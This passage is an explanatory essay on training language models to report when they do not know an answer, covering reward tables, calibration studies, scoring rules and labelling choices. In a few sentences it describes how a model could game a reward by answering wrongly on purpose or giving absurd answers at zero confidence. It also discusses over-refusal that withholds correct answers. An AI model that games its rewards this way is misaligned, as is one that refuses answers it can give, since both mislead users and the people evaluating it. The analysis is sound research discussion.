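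2. The researchers save several versions of the model during the first stage and check which questions each version can answer. They then train the judgment on all of them. The same question can have the label "no" for an early version and "yes" for a later one, so the judgment has to follow the model's changing knowledge and can't just memorise which questions are hard.
3. Reinforcement learning joins the two. The model thinks briefly, says whether it can answer, then either answers or explains why it can't. The reward depends on whether its decision matches the question's label and on the quality of what follows.

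| Label of the question | Model's response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Can answer | Right answer | +2 |
| Can answer | Wrong answer | −1.5 |
| Can answer | Declines | −1 |
| Cannot answer | Declines with a valid explanation | +0.5 |
| Cannot answer | Declines with an invalid explanation | −0.5 |
| Cannot answer | Right answer | −0.5 |
| Cannot answer | Wrong answer | −2 |

These rewards imply a confidence threshold, just as an exam penalty does. Suppose the model is right whenever the label says it can answer and wrong otherwise, and that its explanations are always valid. If *a* is the chance that the label says it can answer, the average reward is 2*a* − 2(1 − *a*) for answering and 0.5(1 − *a*) − *a* for declining. Answering has the higher average reward when *a* is above 5/11, or about 45%. A developer who wanted a more cautious model would have to change the rewards.

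The second-to-last row is a poor fit for recall failures. If a model usually misses a fact but recalls it while thinking this time, it loses half a point for answering correctly, but would have gained half a point by declining. The reward therefore discourages some of the recall that thinking makes possible.

On the 1,000 questions left out of training, Qwen2.5-7B did as follows.

| Stage | Accuracy | AUROC | Says it can answer, but is wrong | Says it can't, but would be right |
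|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68.3% | 12.2% |
| After stage 1 | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60.1% | 28.3% |
| After stage 2 | 69.9% | 0.770 | 47.8% | 18.7% |
| After stage 3 | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43.2% | 18.4% |

The first error column is a share of the questions the model gets wrong, and the second is a share of those it gets right. Training greatly reduced false claims to know, but they remained common, and false claims not to know became more frequent. Repeated runs gave similar AUROCs, averaging 0.811. Their accuracy averaged 68.0%, too close to the original model's 67.2% to be a clear gain.

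The judgment also needs retraining after later updates. Fu and colleagues taught the model three batches of facts in turn. When they trained the judgment only after the first batch, its AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754, and the model claimed it could answer 75% of the questions it got wrong, up from 46%. Retraining after each batch kept the AUROC near 0.80 and lowered that share to about 20%.

Like a human feeling of knowing, the trained judgment can also rise when accuracy doesn't. Among 1,149 questions that the model answered wrongly in all 16 attempts, its average judgment was 0.41 when the wrong answers varied most and 0.81 when they varied least. In another test, adding false but related sentences before the question raised the average from 0.60 to 0.77, although accuracy fell slightly. Koriat's participants also felt surer when more came to mind, whether or not it was correct. Fu and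 colleagues didn't run these tests on the original model, so the training may have preserved this weakness rather than created it.

### Rewarding accurate self-reports

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained self-reports by a different method. They asked the model each question in one conversation and, in a separate one, asked whether it knew the answer, so that it couldn't judge from what it had just written. They made many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights and scored each copy. Then they moved the original model's weights towards those of the best-scoring copies and repeated the process.

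A copy earned one point for a correct answer and one for a self-report that matched the result. Without the point for correctness, a model could earn full marks by answering wrongly on purpose and saying it didn't know. Under the combined score, a model gains by saying "yes" when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

Before training, when asked whether it knew the answer, Qwen2.5-3B answered "yes" for 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, the rates were 71% and 31%. These rates are calculated from the published results. The model answered "yes" much more often after training, but its answers also distinguished much better between questions it got right and questions it got wrong. All five models tested improved on a measure that corrects for a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no".

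Park and colleagues also checked whether models were only learning to recognise familiar subjects. They taught a model invented facts, then trained its self-reports on ordinary trivia. Its self-reports about the invented facts improved too, although the trivia training didn't include them. Familiarity from the original training text can't explain that improvement, but the invented names may have become familiar while the model was being taught the facts.

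Their results for commercial models show that a careless rule for abstaining could withhold more right answers than wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it did not know the answers to about 18% of the questions, but answered 82% of those correctly when simply asked. If a product withheld the answer whenever the model said it did not know, it would lose about 15 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 3 wrong ones.

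A yes-or-no report also forces one threshold on every user. A developer can instead train a model to state a confidence c between 0 and 1, and charge it (1 − c)² when it is right and c² when it is wrong. If its real chance of being right is p, the average charge is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

which is lowest when c equals p. With a 60% chance of being right, a model pays 0.40 on average for claiming certainty and 0.24 for saying 60%. A doctor could then ignore answers below 95% while a quiz player accepted anything above 30%. This rule rewards honest confidence but not knowledge, so it needs a separate reward for right answers. Otherwise a model could do very well by giving absurd answers with a confidence of zero.

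Steyvers and Peters describe a 2024 training method by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues that rewards a model for conveying its uncertainty accurately to a listener. They report that it made the model's stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Fu and colleagues mention R-Tuning, which teaches models to say that they don't know. They also mention later work on the conflict between learning answers and learning to decline. That conflict is serious for rare facts, because the same questions can be used to train a model both to answer and to decline.

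### What should decide when a model says "I don't know"?

To train a model to abstain, a developer needs to label some questions "answer" and others "I don't know". Rarity is the easiest basis for these labels because page views and document counts are available before anyone tests the model. However, it is the least suited to training honesty of the three bases considered here.

For example, Gemini-3-Pro with thinking recalls about 78% of the rare facts in WikiProfile. If a developer labelled all of them "I don't know", about 78% of the labels would teach the model to deny knowing something it can recall. Even with a penalty of 3 points for each error, the model would do better by answering every question, because answering scores better than abstaining when accuracy is above 75%. The true share of mistaken labels is probably higher, because WikiProfile's standard for recall is strict.

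The rule would fail on famous subjects too. Strong associations cause many of the errors there, and a model trained to be confident whenever a subject is famous would state those errors confidently. Labels based on rarity would also be the same for a small model and a large one, although the large one can recall far more facts.

Measured accuracy avoids these problems because the labels depend on the model's own results. The developer asks each question perhaps 20 times and labels it "I don't know" if the share of right answers is below a chosen threshold. This requires an answer key, and the labels depend on the test conditions. Suppose a model correctly names a bassist in 2 of 20 attempts without thinking and 17 of 20 with it. If the product allows thinking, labels from the first test would train the model to say "I don't know" to a question it can usually answer. Labels also go out of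 date after each update, as the experiments by Fu and colleagues show.

Mistaken beliefs are a problem for this method. If a model always repeats a birthday that an obituary misprinted, its measured accuracy is zero, so the label is "I don't know". But nothing in the model's behaviour distinguishes this belief from a true one. Training on the label could teach it to decline that one question without helping it notice other misprints, so it would be better to correct the date.

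The third basis is an internal signal, such as how much the model's answers vary. It needs no answer key, so a developer can label any number of questions, including ones nobody has answered. It also fits the idea that a model is honest when what it says matches its own state. But training can copy the signal's blind spots. If the model wrongly answers "isolationism" 21 times in a row, the label will be "answer", and the model will learn to be confident in that mistake.

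| Basis for "I don't know" | What it needs | Rare fact the model can recall | Repeated wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity | Page views or document counts | Refuses | Answers if the subject is famous |
| Measured accuracy | Answer key and many attempts | Answers | Refuses, at least on questions in training |
| Internal signal | Access to the model, or many attempts | Usually answers | Answers |

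Measured accuracy is the best main target, provided that the developer measures it with the same thinking and search tools users will have. Developers can use an internal signal to extend the labels to questions without an answer key. Rarity is still useful for choosing which questions to include, because a training set of popular facts would give a model little practice on questions it might get wrong.

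### Train the model's reports, or show users a signal?

A developer could also leave the model's answers unchanged and display a separate warning, such as a percentage computed from several sampled answers. This avoids the risk of teaching false refusals, and the model can't learn to manipulate a number that isn't used in its training.

Fu and colleagues' results give some support to this caution. EliCal, an existing method that trains a model to report its confidence, raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.688 to 0.810 without any new facts. The probability of the answer, which needs no training, reached only 0.730. But EliCal also lowered the model's accuracy on the quiz questions from 67% to 62%, and on a set of easy science questions from 81% to 50%. A developer can limit this damage by using the trained version only to judge the original model's answers. When Fu and colleagues tried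 this on three other sets of questions, the trained version judged the answers better than the original model did on two sets and worse on the third.

External signals also go out of date. After the main round of fine-tuning on new answers, the AUROC of answer probability fell from 0.730 to 0.541, and none of the signals based on repeated answers exceeded 0.567. A company that updated its model but kept the old warning system would be showing users scores that predict errors little better than chance.

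The way people read answers is a reason to train models to express uncertainty in words. Steyvers and Peters report that people rely heavily on expressions of uncertainty, and that non-experts may be swayed by superficial features such as an answer's length. A "40%" beside three confident paragraphs conflicts with their tone. Words can also carry detail that a single number can't, such as that the model is sure of the year but not the day. Liu and colleagues describe a medical system that says "I don't know" when key patient information is missing, so that a clinician reviews the case.

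The two approaches work better together. A developer can train the model's reports against measured accuracy but keep at least one signal out of training as a check. If the model states a birthday with confidence while its sampled answers give six different dates, the product can run a search or allow more thinking before answering. Frequent disagreements after an update would also suggest that the reports, the signal or both need retraining.
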